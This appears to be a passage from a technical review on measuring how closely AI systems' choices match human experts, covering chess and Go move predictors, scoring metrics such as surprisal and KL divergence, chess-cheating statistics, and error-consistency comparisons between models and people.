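Zhang and colleagues also describe Allie as "skill-calibrated", but they mean that it plays about as well as its opponent. In live games against people rated around 2500, the version without search was set to play at its opponents' level but performed like a player rated 2136. The version that searched longer on difficult moves performed like one rated 2528. The two versions differ greatly in strength, even though their agreement with human moves differs by only 0.2 points. Most of the test positions come from weaker players, so the average agreement is weak evidence of how well a predictor without search describes the best players.

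### When experts calculate

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines predictions for the strongest players. Maia-3 is weakest at this level because its training put everyone rated above 2600 into a single band, which got no more weight than any 100-point band below it. The network therefore had little data on how a player rated 3200 differs from one rated 2700. In one position that Carlson tested, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27 when he raised both players' ratings to 3200, a change he considers too large for the training data to support.

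His system, MATILDA, adds an engine's search to Maia-3 in three steps:

1. Maia-3 scores every legal move as usual, and MATILDA takes the 16 with the highest scores.
2. Stockfish searches those 16 moves and reports how good each one is, how much worse it is than the best, and where it ranks.
3. A small second network compares the 16 moves and raises or lowers the Maia-3 score of each. The usual formula then turns the new scores into probabilities.

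Suppose Maia-3 gives move A a probability of 50%, move B 30% and the other moves 20% combined. Stockfish finds that A loses a piece and B is best. If the second network lowers A's score by 1.5 and raises B's by 1, A falls to 10% and B rises to 72%. The second network learns the size of these adjustments from human games, so it does not simply adopt the engine's choice. Before training, its adjustments are zero, so MATILDA's predictions are identical to Maia-3's. Carlson did not change Maia-3.

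On blitz games by players rated above 3000, MATILDA raised top-choice agreement from 60.1% to 66.1% and reduced average surprisal by 18.5%. When Carlson included slower games, agreement rose from 61.1% to 68.2% and surprisal fell by 21.9%. Surprisal fell by 12% for players rated 2900 to 3000, 4% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and about 0.5% for those rated 2500 to 2800.

Carlson ran Stockfish on all positions from players above 2800, but for players below that level only on the slower games, which were a small share of the total. MATILDA therefore had no search results to use for most of the weaker group, so the last figure is not evidence that search is irrelevant below 2800.

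The group above 3000 also has only 105 players, and ten of them made 39% of the decisions. The improvement was still widespread, with lower surprisal for 91% of the players.

#### Is search responsible?

MATILDA differs from Maia-3 in several ways besides search. It was trained on more games by elite players, and its input includes the game's time limit. To separate the effect of search from these other differences, Carlson ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. He trained two versions from the same random starting point on the same games by players rated above 2800, and gave only one of them Stockfish's results.

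The version without Stockfish was about 0.5% better than Maia-3. For players rated above 3000, the version with Stockfish had 9.6% lower surprisal than the version without. Results from Lc0, an engine that searches differently, gave almost the same benefit up to 3000 and a smaller one, 6.6%, above it. The comparison is convincing evidence that search helped, but both versions were smaller-scale than the final MATILDA, whose total gain was about twice as large. Carlson also trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much the numbers would vary between training runs.

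He takes the result as a sign that elite players calculate. The benefit was greatest, at 41%, where Maia-3's top move lost at least the equivalent of a pawn and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. We would expect this if strong players look ahead and find the flaw in an obvious-looking move.

But there were only 886 such decisions out of about 49,000. Most of the overall gain came from positions where Maia-3's top move was sound and the player still chose Stockfish's. The player could have found that move by calculation, from experience or by studying with an engine. In the half of all decisions where the player did not choose Stockfish's top move, adding search made the predictions about 4% worse. MATILDA has partly learned that elite players often play the engine's move, and it overestimates the probability of that move when they don't.

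#### Who was playing?

A highly rated account might also play an engine's moves because an engine is choosing them. Carlson checked every account in his data and found that openly labelled computer players and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules together made up 76 to 98% of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000, and 59 to 77% between 2900 and 3000. He removed all 2,892 of these accounts before training and testing.

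McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the Lichess database as "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games". That may well be true of the levels they studied, since Carlson found essentially no labelled computer accounts rated between 1000 and 2500. But a researcher who simply selected the highest-rated players would mostly be training a model to predict computers' moves, and any strong program would then appear to play like an expert.

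Carlson calls the remaining accounts "verified-human", but he verified only that they had no computer label and no flag. Someone who copied an engine's moves and was never caught would still be in the data, and would produce the same pattern that he attributes to calculation. His results for six grandmasters whose accounts are publicly known give some reason for caution. For the three rated above 2900, MATILDA reduced surprisal by 4 to 6%, much less than the averages for their rating bands. The samples, which range from 211 to 1,997 decisions per player, are too small to be conclusive.

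Better evidence comes from Go, where Carlson repeated the experiment with a network from the program KataGo that predicts human moves. Search reduced surprisal by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The earlier professionals had no superhuman program to copy or learn from, so their agreement with search must have come from their own skill. The effect is far smaller than in elite chess, but the Go networks trained on much less data, which makes the two hard to compare. Search did not measurably help for strong amateurs, but Carlson used a less thorough search on their positions, so the comparison with professionals is less reliable.

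#### Choosing a predictor for the ranking

A predictor without search can give a low probability to a move that experts would find by calculation. Suppose a program sacrifices a rook, and Maia-3 gives the move a probability of 2%. That may be accurate for club players, but it could be far too low for a grandmaster who sees that the program regains the rook three moves later with an extra pawn. The ranking would then list an ordinary professional move as unlike human play. The appropriate predictor therefore depends on whose judgement the ranking is supposed to represent. Search made Maia worse at predicting club players but helped Allie with players rated about 2300 and above.

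Adding search makes the human probability depend partly on an estimate of each move's value. If the model under test is itself a strong engine, it will tend to choose moves that Stockfish also rates highly, and MATILDA will raise their human probability partly for that reason. Some of the model's apparent agreement with experts would then be agreement between two engines. It seems safest to calculate the ranking with and without search, and to look closely at the moves whose rank changes most.

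Neither ranking will raise the most surprising moves much. MATILDA adjusts only the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities. These include the move played in 99.7% of decisions by players rated above 3000. A move outside the 16 keeps its Maia-3 score, however highly Stockfish would rate it, and its probability changes only because the scores of the 16 change. A chess equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37 would therefore probably stay near the bottom, even if a few grandmasters could have found it.

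## Scoring and ranking the model's choices

An expert predictor estimates the probability that an expert would choose each option. Researchers can turn those probabilities into several scores, which sometimes conflict. Suppose again that experts split 55, 30, 14 and 1% over four options, A, B, C and D. A separate estimate gives the chance of winning after each option, and the model under test picks D.

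| Option | Human probability | Rank | Surprisal (bits) | Value | Value minus experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.14 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.58 | +0.08 |

The experts' average value is 0.498. To find it, one multiplies each option's value by its human probability and adds up the results.

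### Scoring a single choice

Human probability is the easiest score to explain, since D's 1% means that one expert in a hundred would pick it. But its meaning depends on how many reasonable options there are. C's 14% makes it a minority choice here, but if experts were spread evenly over seven options, a choice with 14% would be as popular as any other. Equivalent options also split the probability between them. A Go player can make the same opening move in any of the four corners, so if players don't care which corner they use, none of the four moves can have a probability above 25%.

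An option's rank doesn't reflect the size of the gaps in popularity between options. D comes last of four, and it would still come last if experts had split 26, 25, 25 and 24%. A useful compromise is to add the chosen option's probability to those of all other options that are no more popular. This gives 0.01 for D, 0.15 for C, 0.45 for B and 1 for A. In the even seven-way split, every option gets 1.

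Surprisal contains the same information as human probability, but on a scale that researchers can add up over many cases. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits, and each extra bit means that the probability has halved. (Dividing a surprisal in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits.) D's surprisal is −log₂(0.01), or 6.6 bits. The experts' own average is

0.55 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.14 × 2.84 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 1.46 bits

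D is therefore about 5.2 bits more surprising than the average expert choice. A model that always picked A would have a surprisal of 0.9 bits, less than the experts' own average, because experts sometimes pick B or C. This makes the lowest possible surprisal the wrong target for a model meant to behave like an expert.

Surprisal also depends heavily on very small probabilities, which are hard to check. If the predictor had given D a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, D's surprisal would be 10 bits.

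Top-choice agreement, the crudest of these scores, is zero for B, C and D. It also does not measure the probabilities behind a predictor's first choice, so *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) adds a second measure, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the moves people played. If eight out of ten players choose one move and two choose another, a predictor that gives the moves 80% and 20% scores 0.61, and one that gives them 60% and 40% scores 0.55. This measure is equivalent to average surprisal, because an average of s bits corresponds to a geometric mean of 2 to the power −s.

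### Comparing whole distributions

Some models give a probability to every option instead of naming one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares that whole set of probabilities, m, with the experts' probabilities, p:

KL(model ‖ experts) = sum over all options of m(a) × log₂ [m(a) / p(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.45. Its divergence from the experts is 2.0 bits, nearly all of it due to D.

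Swapping the experts and the model in the formula changes the result. KL(experts ‖ model) is only 0.8 bits, because it weights each option by how often experts choose it, and they hardly ever choose D. KL(model ‖ experts) mainly penalises a model for choosing options that experts avoid, while KL(experts ‖ model) mainly penalises it for neglecting options that experts choose. If the model put all its probability on D, KL(model ‖ experts) would be 6.6 bits, the same as D's surprisal, and KL(experts ‖ model) would be infinite. Anyone who reports a KL divergence should therefore state its direction.

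The second version, KL(experts ‖ predictor), is the amount by which a predictor's average surprisal over many cases exceeds the experts' own average, which is 1.46 bits in the example. The experts' average is the same for every predictor, so the predictor with the lowest average surprisal also has the lowest divergence.

KL divergence is less suitable for a program that always plays the same move in a given position. Researchers can treat the share of the program's search devoted to each move as a probability, but these shares describe search effort, while the experts' probabilities describe how people differ. The two sets of probabilities could differ greatly even if the program always played the experts' favourite move.

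### Why value belongs beside human probability

None of these scores measures how good a choice is. If D lost the game at once and had a value of 0.05 instead of 0.58, its rank and surprisal would not change.

Value alone is just as incomplete. A supervisor who saw only that D scored 0.58 and A scored 0.52 would think the model had found a slightly better option, and would not know that 99 experts in 100 would have done something else. That matters because the value is also an estimate. Plenty of experts have enough experience of A to notice an error in A's value, but very few have any experience of D.

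It seems best to report both numbers for every choice rather than merge them. Sorting by human probability gives the order A, B, C, D, while sorting by value gives D, A, B, C. The disagreement over D is the most useful thing a reviewer could learn from this case, but deciding whether D is a discovery or a mistake takes further investigation.

The size of D's advantage depends on the comparison. D is 0.08 better than what experts would get on average, but only 0.06 better than A, their favourite. The first figure shows how the model compares with a typical expert, and the second shows whether it beats the standard choice.

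### Weighting human probability by value

Sometimes a researcher does need a single score, for example to build a program that plays well but still plays like a person. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which looks for the set of probabilities π that maximises

average value − λ × KL(π ‖ experts)

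The second term is a penalty for departing from human play, and λ sets its size. With the divergence in natural logarithms, the best π for a single decision has a simple form, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, use as their rule for choosing actions:

π(a) is proportional to p(a) × exp(v(a) / λ)

Here p is the human probability and v is the value. Every extra λ of value multiplies an option's weight by e, or about 2.7. A large λ leaves the human probabilities almost unchanged, while a very small one puts nearly all the weight on the option with the highest value. In the four-option example, the weights give these probabilities:

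| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.015 | 47% | 7% | 0% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 1% | 0% | 87% |

At λ = 0.05, D has four times its original probability, but A has gained more percentage points because C has lost most of its share. A was originally 55 times as probable as D. D's value is 0.06 higher than A's, so D overtakes A only when 0.06/λ exceeds the natural logarithm of 55, which is about 4. This requires λ to be below about 0.015.

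This threshold depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. If D's human probability were 0.001, λ would have to fall below 0.0095. If D's value were 0.55 instead of 0.58, the threshold would be about 0.0075. An option with a human probability of exactly zero stays at zero however good it is, so a predictor that rounds small probabilities down to zero will rule out some choices.

Jacob and colleagues found that moderate weighting can make a program both stronger and more human-like. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had reported that search made the chess predictor Maia less accurate, but with a standard engine's search settings. Jacob and colleagues varied the constant c, which has a similar role to λ, in a search formula like AlphaGo's. With a search of only 50 simulated lines, top-choice agreement for players rated around 1900 rose from 53.2% without search to 54.3% at c = 2, then fell to 52.4%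 at c = 0.5. The best gain was 0.5 points for players rated around 1500 and 0.2 points for those around 1100. In Go, search raised agreement with professionals from 57.8% to 58.5%. The versions with search also won more than 85% of their games against the networks they were built on.

Their results were different for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances in which everybody moves at once. They used the version in which players cannot talk to one another. At λ = 0.1, piKL matched human moves about as often as a network that only imitated people, and its average score was 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it scored slightly better than search without human weighting and also predicted human moves better. Even a program designed only to win seems to benefit from staying fairly close to human habits when some of the other players behave like people.

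Hu and colleagues used a range of λ values to represent players of different skill in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. A network that imitated human games averaged 19.7 points when it played with a copy of itself. Their improved network averaged 21.8 with λ = 10 and 22.7 with λ = 1. These λ values cannot be compared with the 0.05 in the four-option example, because λ has the same units as value, which is measured in points in Hanabi but as a chance of winning in that example.

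To rank a model's choices, a researcher can fit λ to new expert decisions by picking the setting with the lowest average surprisal. The fitted probabilities may describe strong experts better than the original probabilities do. But a researcher who chooses a small λ for some other reason is mostly ranking choices by value, and should not call the result a measure of how human the choices are.

### KataGo's human-trained network

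Go players can already see human probability and value side by side. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* describes an additional network, released in July 2024, that predicts people's moves. The user loads it alongside the normal network and chooses whose moves it should predict. KataGo's analysis can then include human move probabilities as well as the program's own, and the third-party library in Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2* stores the two sets separately.

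The user can choose any amateur rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan. (Improving players count down to 1 kyu, then move up through the dan grades.) Each rank has two settings, for play before and after AlphaZero-style openings became popular. AlphaZero is AlphaGo's self-taught successor. For professionals, the user picks a year between 1800 and 2023.

These settings can change a ranking a lot. In one position from the release notes, the network predicts that 20-kyu players will follow their opponent's last move, while 9-dan players will attack a weak point farther away. The year also matters. According to the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, the network's predictions for an early corner invasion change sharply between 2017 and 2018, when professionals were learning from the new programs. A program that plays this invasion might seem strange when compared with professionals from 2012 but ordinary when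 compared with those from 2022.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the predictions to decide which mistakes a student should review. Suppose two mistakes each lower the student's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. In the first case, 70% of players at the student's rank would have found the right move, and in the second only 3% would. The first mistake is more useful to study.

Another suggestion, from a contributor to *KataGo v1.15.x*, is to estimate a player's rank from a complete game by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each rank setting gives to the player's moves. If the 5-kyu setting gives two moves probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the 1-dan setting gives them 0.1 and 0.4, multiplying the probabilities (which is equivalent to adding their logarithms) gives 0.02 and 0.04, so 1 dan is twice as likely as 5 kyu if both ranks were equally likely beforehand.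 The contributor also suggested reducing the influence of extremely surprising moves, since the network may not be reliable for those moves.

The developers also warn that the network doesn't use search. They compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for looking ahead), and expect the network to be less accurate for high-dan players who read well.

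Hsueh and Ikeda independently tested the network on 1,000 games at each amateur rank from the Fox Go server. When the network was set to the players' rank, its top choice matched their move 40.0% of the time for 16-kyu players and 56.3% of the time for 9-dan players. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the players' moves rose from 0.098 to 0.247, so average surprisal fell from 3.4 to 2.0 bits.

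Hsueh and Ikeda also found a systematic error: people often reply close to their opponent's last move, but the network's predicted moves were too far away, especially at the weaker ranks. This may be because the network's input, as they describe it, leaves out the last few positions. In one game between 1-kyu players, White replied right next to Black's last stone, a natural response to a fight in that area. The network gave this reply a probability of 0.077. Adjusting the predictions to favour nearby moves raised the probability to 0.413, which reduced the move's surprisal from 3.7 to 1.3 bits. The adjustment also raised top-choice agreement at every rank they tested, by 6.8 points at 16 kyu and 1.5 points at 9 dan.

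The network also didn't play at the strength it was set to. When it was set to 8 kyu and always played its most probable move, it won 82.5% of 200 games against GNU Go, a program of about that rank. When it picked moves at random according to its own probabilities, it won only 28%. Hsueh and Ikeda explain the first result as a kind of majority vote. If six players in ten find the winning move, always choosing the most popular move wins every time. They suspect that random picking does badly because one terrible move can ruin a game. A program whose top choice often agrees with 8-kyu players may therefore be stronger than most of them.

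### When a better move helps

An option's value also depends on who will make the decisions that follow. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when a chess assistant should step in. A strong engine values a move by assuming that excellent moves will follow, so a club player who takes its advice may reach a position that is winning in theory but too difficult to play.

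Narayanan and colleagues trained a single network on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict the next move of a player of any given rating and the result if people at that level finish the game. Their assistant compares the player's expected result after the best move with the expected result if the player chooses alone. In the four-option example, if the values already assume that experts will finish the game, this gap is D's 0.08 advantage. An assistant that steps in for gaps above 0.05 would suggest D, but one with a threshold of 0.10 would not. If D is worth 0.58 only when an engine finishes the game, and 0.45 when an expert does, suggesting it would lower the expert's expected result.

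In simulated games with one intervention each, recommending the move with the highest human value produced a higher win rate than recommending Stockfish's top move. The difference was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Recommending Stockfish's move worked better once the assistant could intervene often, presumably because the assistant was then making many of the later moves. The human-value method was ahead when the assistant replaced up to about 50% of moves for players rated 800, but only up to 5% for those rated 2400.

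The researchers then tested 20 people from local chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Each game started just after a move chosen by a person, by Stockfish or by the human-value method, and the participant played on against the human-trained network. The human-value moves led to significantly better results than either alternative for players rated below 2000, and at the lowest level the difference was more than 35 percentage points. For the strongest players, results did not differ between the human-value moves and Stockfish's.

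These large effects come from unusual positions. The researchers selected positions where their network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because finding a typical difference might have taken tens of thousands of games. This also tends to select positions where the network is wrong, which could explain why the advantage disappeared for strong players. Participants also could not reject suggestions. The study is good evidence that an engine's best move can be a poor recommendation for a person, but weak evidence of how much such an assistant would help in ordinary play.

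Anyone who ranks choices by estimated value should state whose later play the estimate assumes. Engine values suit a program that will make all the later decisions itself. If the program only advises people, the relevant value is what those people can achieve after taking the advice.

### From one choice to many

Averaging over many cases can hide large differences in behaviour. Suppose a program faces 100 decisions exactly like the four-option example, and picks A 90 times and D 10 times. Its average surprisal is 1.44 bits, almost identical to the experts' 1.46, because the low surprisal of A offsets the high surprisal of D. But experts would pick D about once in 100 decisions, and the chance that they would pick it ten or more times is less than one in a million.

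Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting the distribution of surprisal, such as the number of choices above 6 bits compared with the number expected from experts. Top-choice agreement would also have shown the difference here, since the program picks the experts' favourite 90% of the time, compared with 55% for an average expert.

The best baseline is a group of held-out experts, whose decisions the predictor has not seen in training. Real predictors make errors that cause experts' decisions to look more surprising than they are. Without this baseline, a program that averages 2.6 bits may seem unlike an expert, even if held-out experts average 2.5 bits on the same positions.

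Every average also needs a confidence interval. If a program matches the experts' favourite in 540 of 1,000 independent positions, the usual 95% interval is 54% plus or minus 3.1 points. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 38,000 positions. Hsueh and Ikeda give intervals for their win rates, and the 82.5% from 200 games has a margin of 5.3 points.

Positions from the same game are not independent, since one odd plan can produce a dozen odd moves. If each game has 30 positions and results within a game have a correlation of just 0.05, the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if positions were independent. A simple way to allow for this is to draw whole games at random from the data, with replacement, recalculate the average, and repeat a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. For experts, it may be better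 to draw people instead of games, keeping each person's data together, because a few prolific players can dominate a data set.

### Catching chess cheats

Statistical tests for chess cheating use the same test with the roles reversed. They compare a person's moves with an engine's and treat too much agreement as suspicious. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who developed a well-known method, explains its mathematics in his 2024 University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Week 5B*.

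Regan does not train a network on human moves. He starts with an engine's value for every legal move and calculates how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each one. The obvious formula makes a move's probability proportional to exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse the move is than the best one and β is a constant. This is piKL's weighting with equal human probabilities for every move, and Regan found that it fails in chess. The formula he used from 2011 to 2019 works much better:

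p(move) = p(best move) raised to the power exp[(loss / s)^c]

The numbers s and c describe the player. A player with a small s notices small differences in value, and c changes how quickly the probability of choosing a move falls as the loss in value grows. The probabilities must add up to one, which determines the probability of the best move.

For the values in the four-option example, with s = 0.1 and c = 1, this formula gives D a probability of 50%, A 28%, B 21% and C 1%, but experts in the example choose D 1% of the time. The formula always makes the move the engine rates highest the most probable, so it cannot represent a good move that people overlook.

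Regan noticed a related problem when an engine gave two moves exactly the same value. In 58% of these cases, players chose the move the engine listed first. The other move had usually looked worse earlier in the engine's search, and apparently it looked worse to people too. His later model therefore predicts moves from the values the engine found at shallower levels of search, and judges their quality only by the deepest values. It gives the highest probability to an inferior move in 10 to 20% of positions, which represents the traps that players at a given level tend to fall into. Its predictions are 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate.

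To test a player, one compares the number of matches with the engine's first choice, M, with the number expected from an honest player of the same rating:

z = (M − sum of p) / √(sum of p × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of a match in each position. Suppose an honest player has a 55% chance of matching the engine on each of 200 decisions. They would match about 110 times, with a standard deviation of 7. A player who matches 135 times has a z-score of about 3.6. If the model is right, an honest player would match at least that often in about one in 5,000 tests. Regan's improved predictions seem to raise cheating players' z-scores by about 0.5, which in this example would lower that probability to roughly one in 40,000.

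A researcher can apply this test to a program by counting how often it picks the experts' favourite and calculating the number expected from held-out experts. A large negative z-score means the program agrees with experts less often than they agree with one another, and a large positive one means it is more conventional than they are.

Testing many players or choices produces some extreme results by chance. Among 10,000 honest chess players, about two would reach the z-score in this example. If a program chose exactly as experts do, it would still choose D about 100 times in 10,000 decisions like the four-option example.

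## Testing whether agreement comes from similar reasoning

A program can pick the experts' favourite option as often as experts do without reasoning the way they do. If a chess player leaves a queen undefended, a grandmaster and an engine will both take it, but their agreement shows only that both recognise a good move. To learn about reasoning from choices alone, researchers have to set aside agreement that comes from both being right. They can compare mistakes, choose cases where different ways of reasoning lead to different choices, or fit one small model of decision-making to both people and machines.

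### Errors on the same cases

Error consistency is how far two parties err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring it with Cohen's kappa, which researchers in psychology, medicine and the social sciences already used to compare people's answers. Here each answer counts only as right or wrong:

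κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and an expert in 90%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so they would agree by chance in 74%. If they actually agree in 80% of cases, kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. Both are then wrong in five of every 100 cases, compared with the two expected by chance.

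In this example, the model makes 20 errors and the expert only ten, so they must differ in at least ten cases, which limits kappa to about 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) add in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa is zero if one party never errs. A strong chess engine may therefore have a low kappa with people simply because it plays better.

They recommend using cases that people get right half the time, because kappa is then easy to interpret. If a model copied a person's result, right or wrong, in 30% of cases and answered independently in the rest, kappa would be 0.3, however accurate the model was. Kappa can be 0.3 without any copying, but the comparison gives a sense of its size.

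A positive kappa can also arise just because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half the cases are clear, and the model and the expert each get 95% of them right. The other half are unclear, and each gets 55% right. Within each half, their errors are unrelated. Each is right in 75% of cases overall, so they would be expected to agree by chance in 62.5% of cases. They actually agree in 70.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.21. That is almost as high as in the first example, even though they share no way of reasoning. Calculating kappa separately for cases of similar difficulty helps, provided that the researcher judges difficulty by something other than the errors, such as how blurred a picture is.

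The measure also works only if every case has a right answer, and a choice between two reasonable treatments may not have one. It also doesn't compare the errors themselves. If one party calls a photograph of a dog a bear and the other calls it a truck, they count as agreeing because both are wrong.

### From 2020 to current models

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency, measured by kappa, to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In a test with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, kappa was 0.331 between one person and another, but only 0.068 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks had a kappa of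 0.711 with each other.

The researchers concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. But when decisions are noisy, even two people who reason in the same way may make mistakes on different pictures, so a model's kappa with people should be compared with the kappa between people, not with 1.

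Klein and colleagues reanalysed results of this kind and still found a general gap between people and machines, but many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. In their simulations, the 95% interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people on a newer set of distorted images.

Part of the gap depended on how much detail was in the pictures the networks were given. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark on which people have an average kappa of 0.43 with one another. The best earlier model, Google's image generator Imagen, had reached 0.31, and other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures made its errors more like people's. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64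 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures in the same way for OpenCLIP, a network that does not generate images, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring them instead raised it to 0.37.

Only the pictures given to OpenCLIP had changed. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second take in little of its fine detail, and blurring removed that detail for the network too. It also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, which made a higher kappa possible. Researchers comparing a model with experts could easily mistake a difference in information for a difference in reasoning. A doctor who examined the patient and a model that received only the notes may make errors on different cases even if they weigh evidence in the same way.

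In a small test, the errors of some current models matched people's as consistently as people's errors matched each other's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) asked 45 models to name 80 black silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people. The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People were right 72% of the time and had an average kappa of 0.489 with one another. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four had a kappa with people at least that high, and the typical kappa of the other 30 was about a fifth lower.

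Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, 0.589. The later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate but scored only 0.329 and 0.389. With 80 pictures, the margins of error are too wide to rank individual models, but the results do not suggest that errors become more human as accuracy improves. Kappa also varied widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81. These people were ordinary observers naming everyday objects, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same models err like chess masters or doctors.

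### Building diagnostic cases

A case is diagnostic if different ways of reasoning lead to different choices, and most cases are not. Athreya and Malladi show algebraically that a model's accuracy and its agreement with people's most common answer can differ only where that answer is wrong. Among their 80 silhouettes, an image network called SigLIP named 67 correctly and matched the most common answer on 60. On the pictures people usually got wrong, it therefore gave the right answer seven more times than it repeated the usual mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 named 62 correctly and matched the most common answer on 65, so on those same pictures it repeated the usual mistake three more times than it gave the right answer.

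In chess, a researcher can look for positions in which expert habit and the best move differ:

1. Find positions in which an expert predictor gives one move a high probability but a separate value estimate rates another move clearly higher. The habitual move should not be the engine's second choice, because a program that merely searched too briefly might then pick it.
2. Show the positions to experts who were not in the predictor's training data, to check that the habit is really theirs. A predictor without search can underestimate how often strong players see through an obvious move, as the comparison of Maia-3 with MATILDA suggested.
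3. Add similar positions in which the habitual move is also the best, to catch programs that always make, or always avoid, that kind of move.
4. Before testing the model, write down which move each way of reasoning should produce.

Suppose that in 100 such positions experts make the habitual move 60 times, the best move 25 times and some other move 15 times. A program that finds the best move 90 times does not share the habit. Two weaker programs might each find the best move 25 times, like the experts, but one makes the habitual move 60 times and the other only 15. They are equally accurate, but only the first has the same pattern of mistakes as the experts.

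A researcher can also alter a case and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a set of chess positions offers a familiar bishop sacrifice that exposes the enemy king, and experts play it 80% of the time. Moving one pawn in each position lets a defending piece reach the king in time, and experts then play the sacrifice only 10% of the time. A program that plays it in 80% of the original positions and 78% of the altered ones has learned to recognize the attack without learning why it works. The researcher should also test changes that don't affect which move is best, such as swapping White and Black throughout. If a program's choices vary as much after these changes as after the pawn move, its response to the pawn move probably doesn't reflect chess judgement.

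These tests are better at ruling out similar reasoning than at establishing it. A program that ignores the pawn cannot be using it as experts do. But a program that responds correctly to the pawn might have calculated every reply, while a grandmaster saw at a glance that the attack would fail.

Pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture are also diagnostic cases. Among people's answers that match either the shape or the texture, 96% match the shape. OpenCLIP's figure was 60%, but it rose to 96%, with no change to the network, when Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures, because blurring removes much of the texture. The score also leaves out pictures where the answer fits neither object, so a model can score highly by following the shape in a few pictures and naming unrelated objects for the rest.

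### Fitting one small model to people and machines

A cognitive model is a simple formula for how someone decides. It has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, that stand for things such as memory or caution. Researchers can fit the same formula separately to people and machines, then compare the parameters. Fitting it requires only their choices or judgements, not the right answers.

Fitting a cognitive model to players' choices in a board game might reveal more than measuring their accuracy. In four-in-a-row, players take turns placing pieces and try to line up four of their own. A cognitive model of a player could have one parameter for how many moves the player looks ahead and another for how often the player overlooks something visible on the board. Suppose a person and a self-taught program of the AlphaZero type each miss 20% of their opponent's threats. The person misses 20%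 of threats both one and three moves away, while the program misses 2% of the near threats and 38% of the distant ones. Fitting the model would give the person a high rate of oversight and the program a short search, even though both make the same number of errors.

The fit is useful only if the test includes both kinds of threat. If every threat were three moves away, overlooking pieces and searching too briefly would produce much the same choices, and many combinations of the two parameters would fit equally well. A careful researcher first simulates players with known parameters and checks that the fitting procedure recovers them.

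### How people and language models judge causes

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 university students on 11 kinds of question about cause and effect. In every question, two separate causes could each produce the same effect. The students read stories about weather, economics or sociology and rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of the causes or the effect was, given what they knew about the other two.

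A wet lawn has the same structure, with rain and a sprinkler as the causes. The researchers' formula for the probability of the effect is

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

The m values are the strengths of the two causes. If a cause is absent, its bracket drops out of the formula. The number b is the chance that something the story does not mention, such as a neighbour's hose, produces the effect. If b is 0.1 and both causes have a strength of 0.8, the lawn is wet 10% of the time with neither cause, 82% with one and 96% with both.

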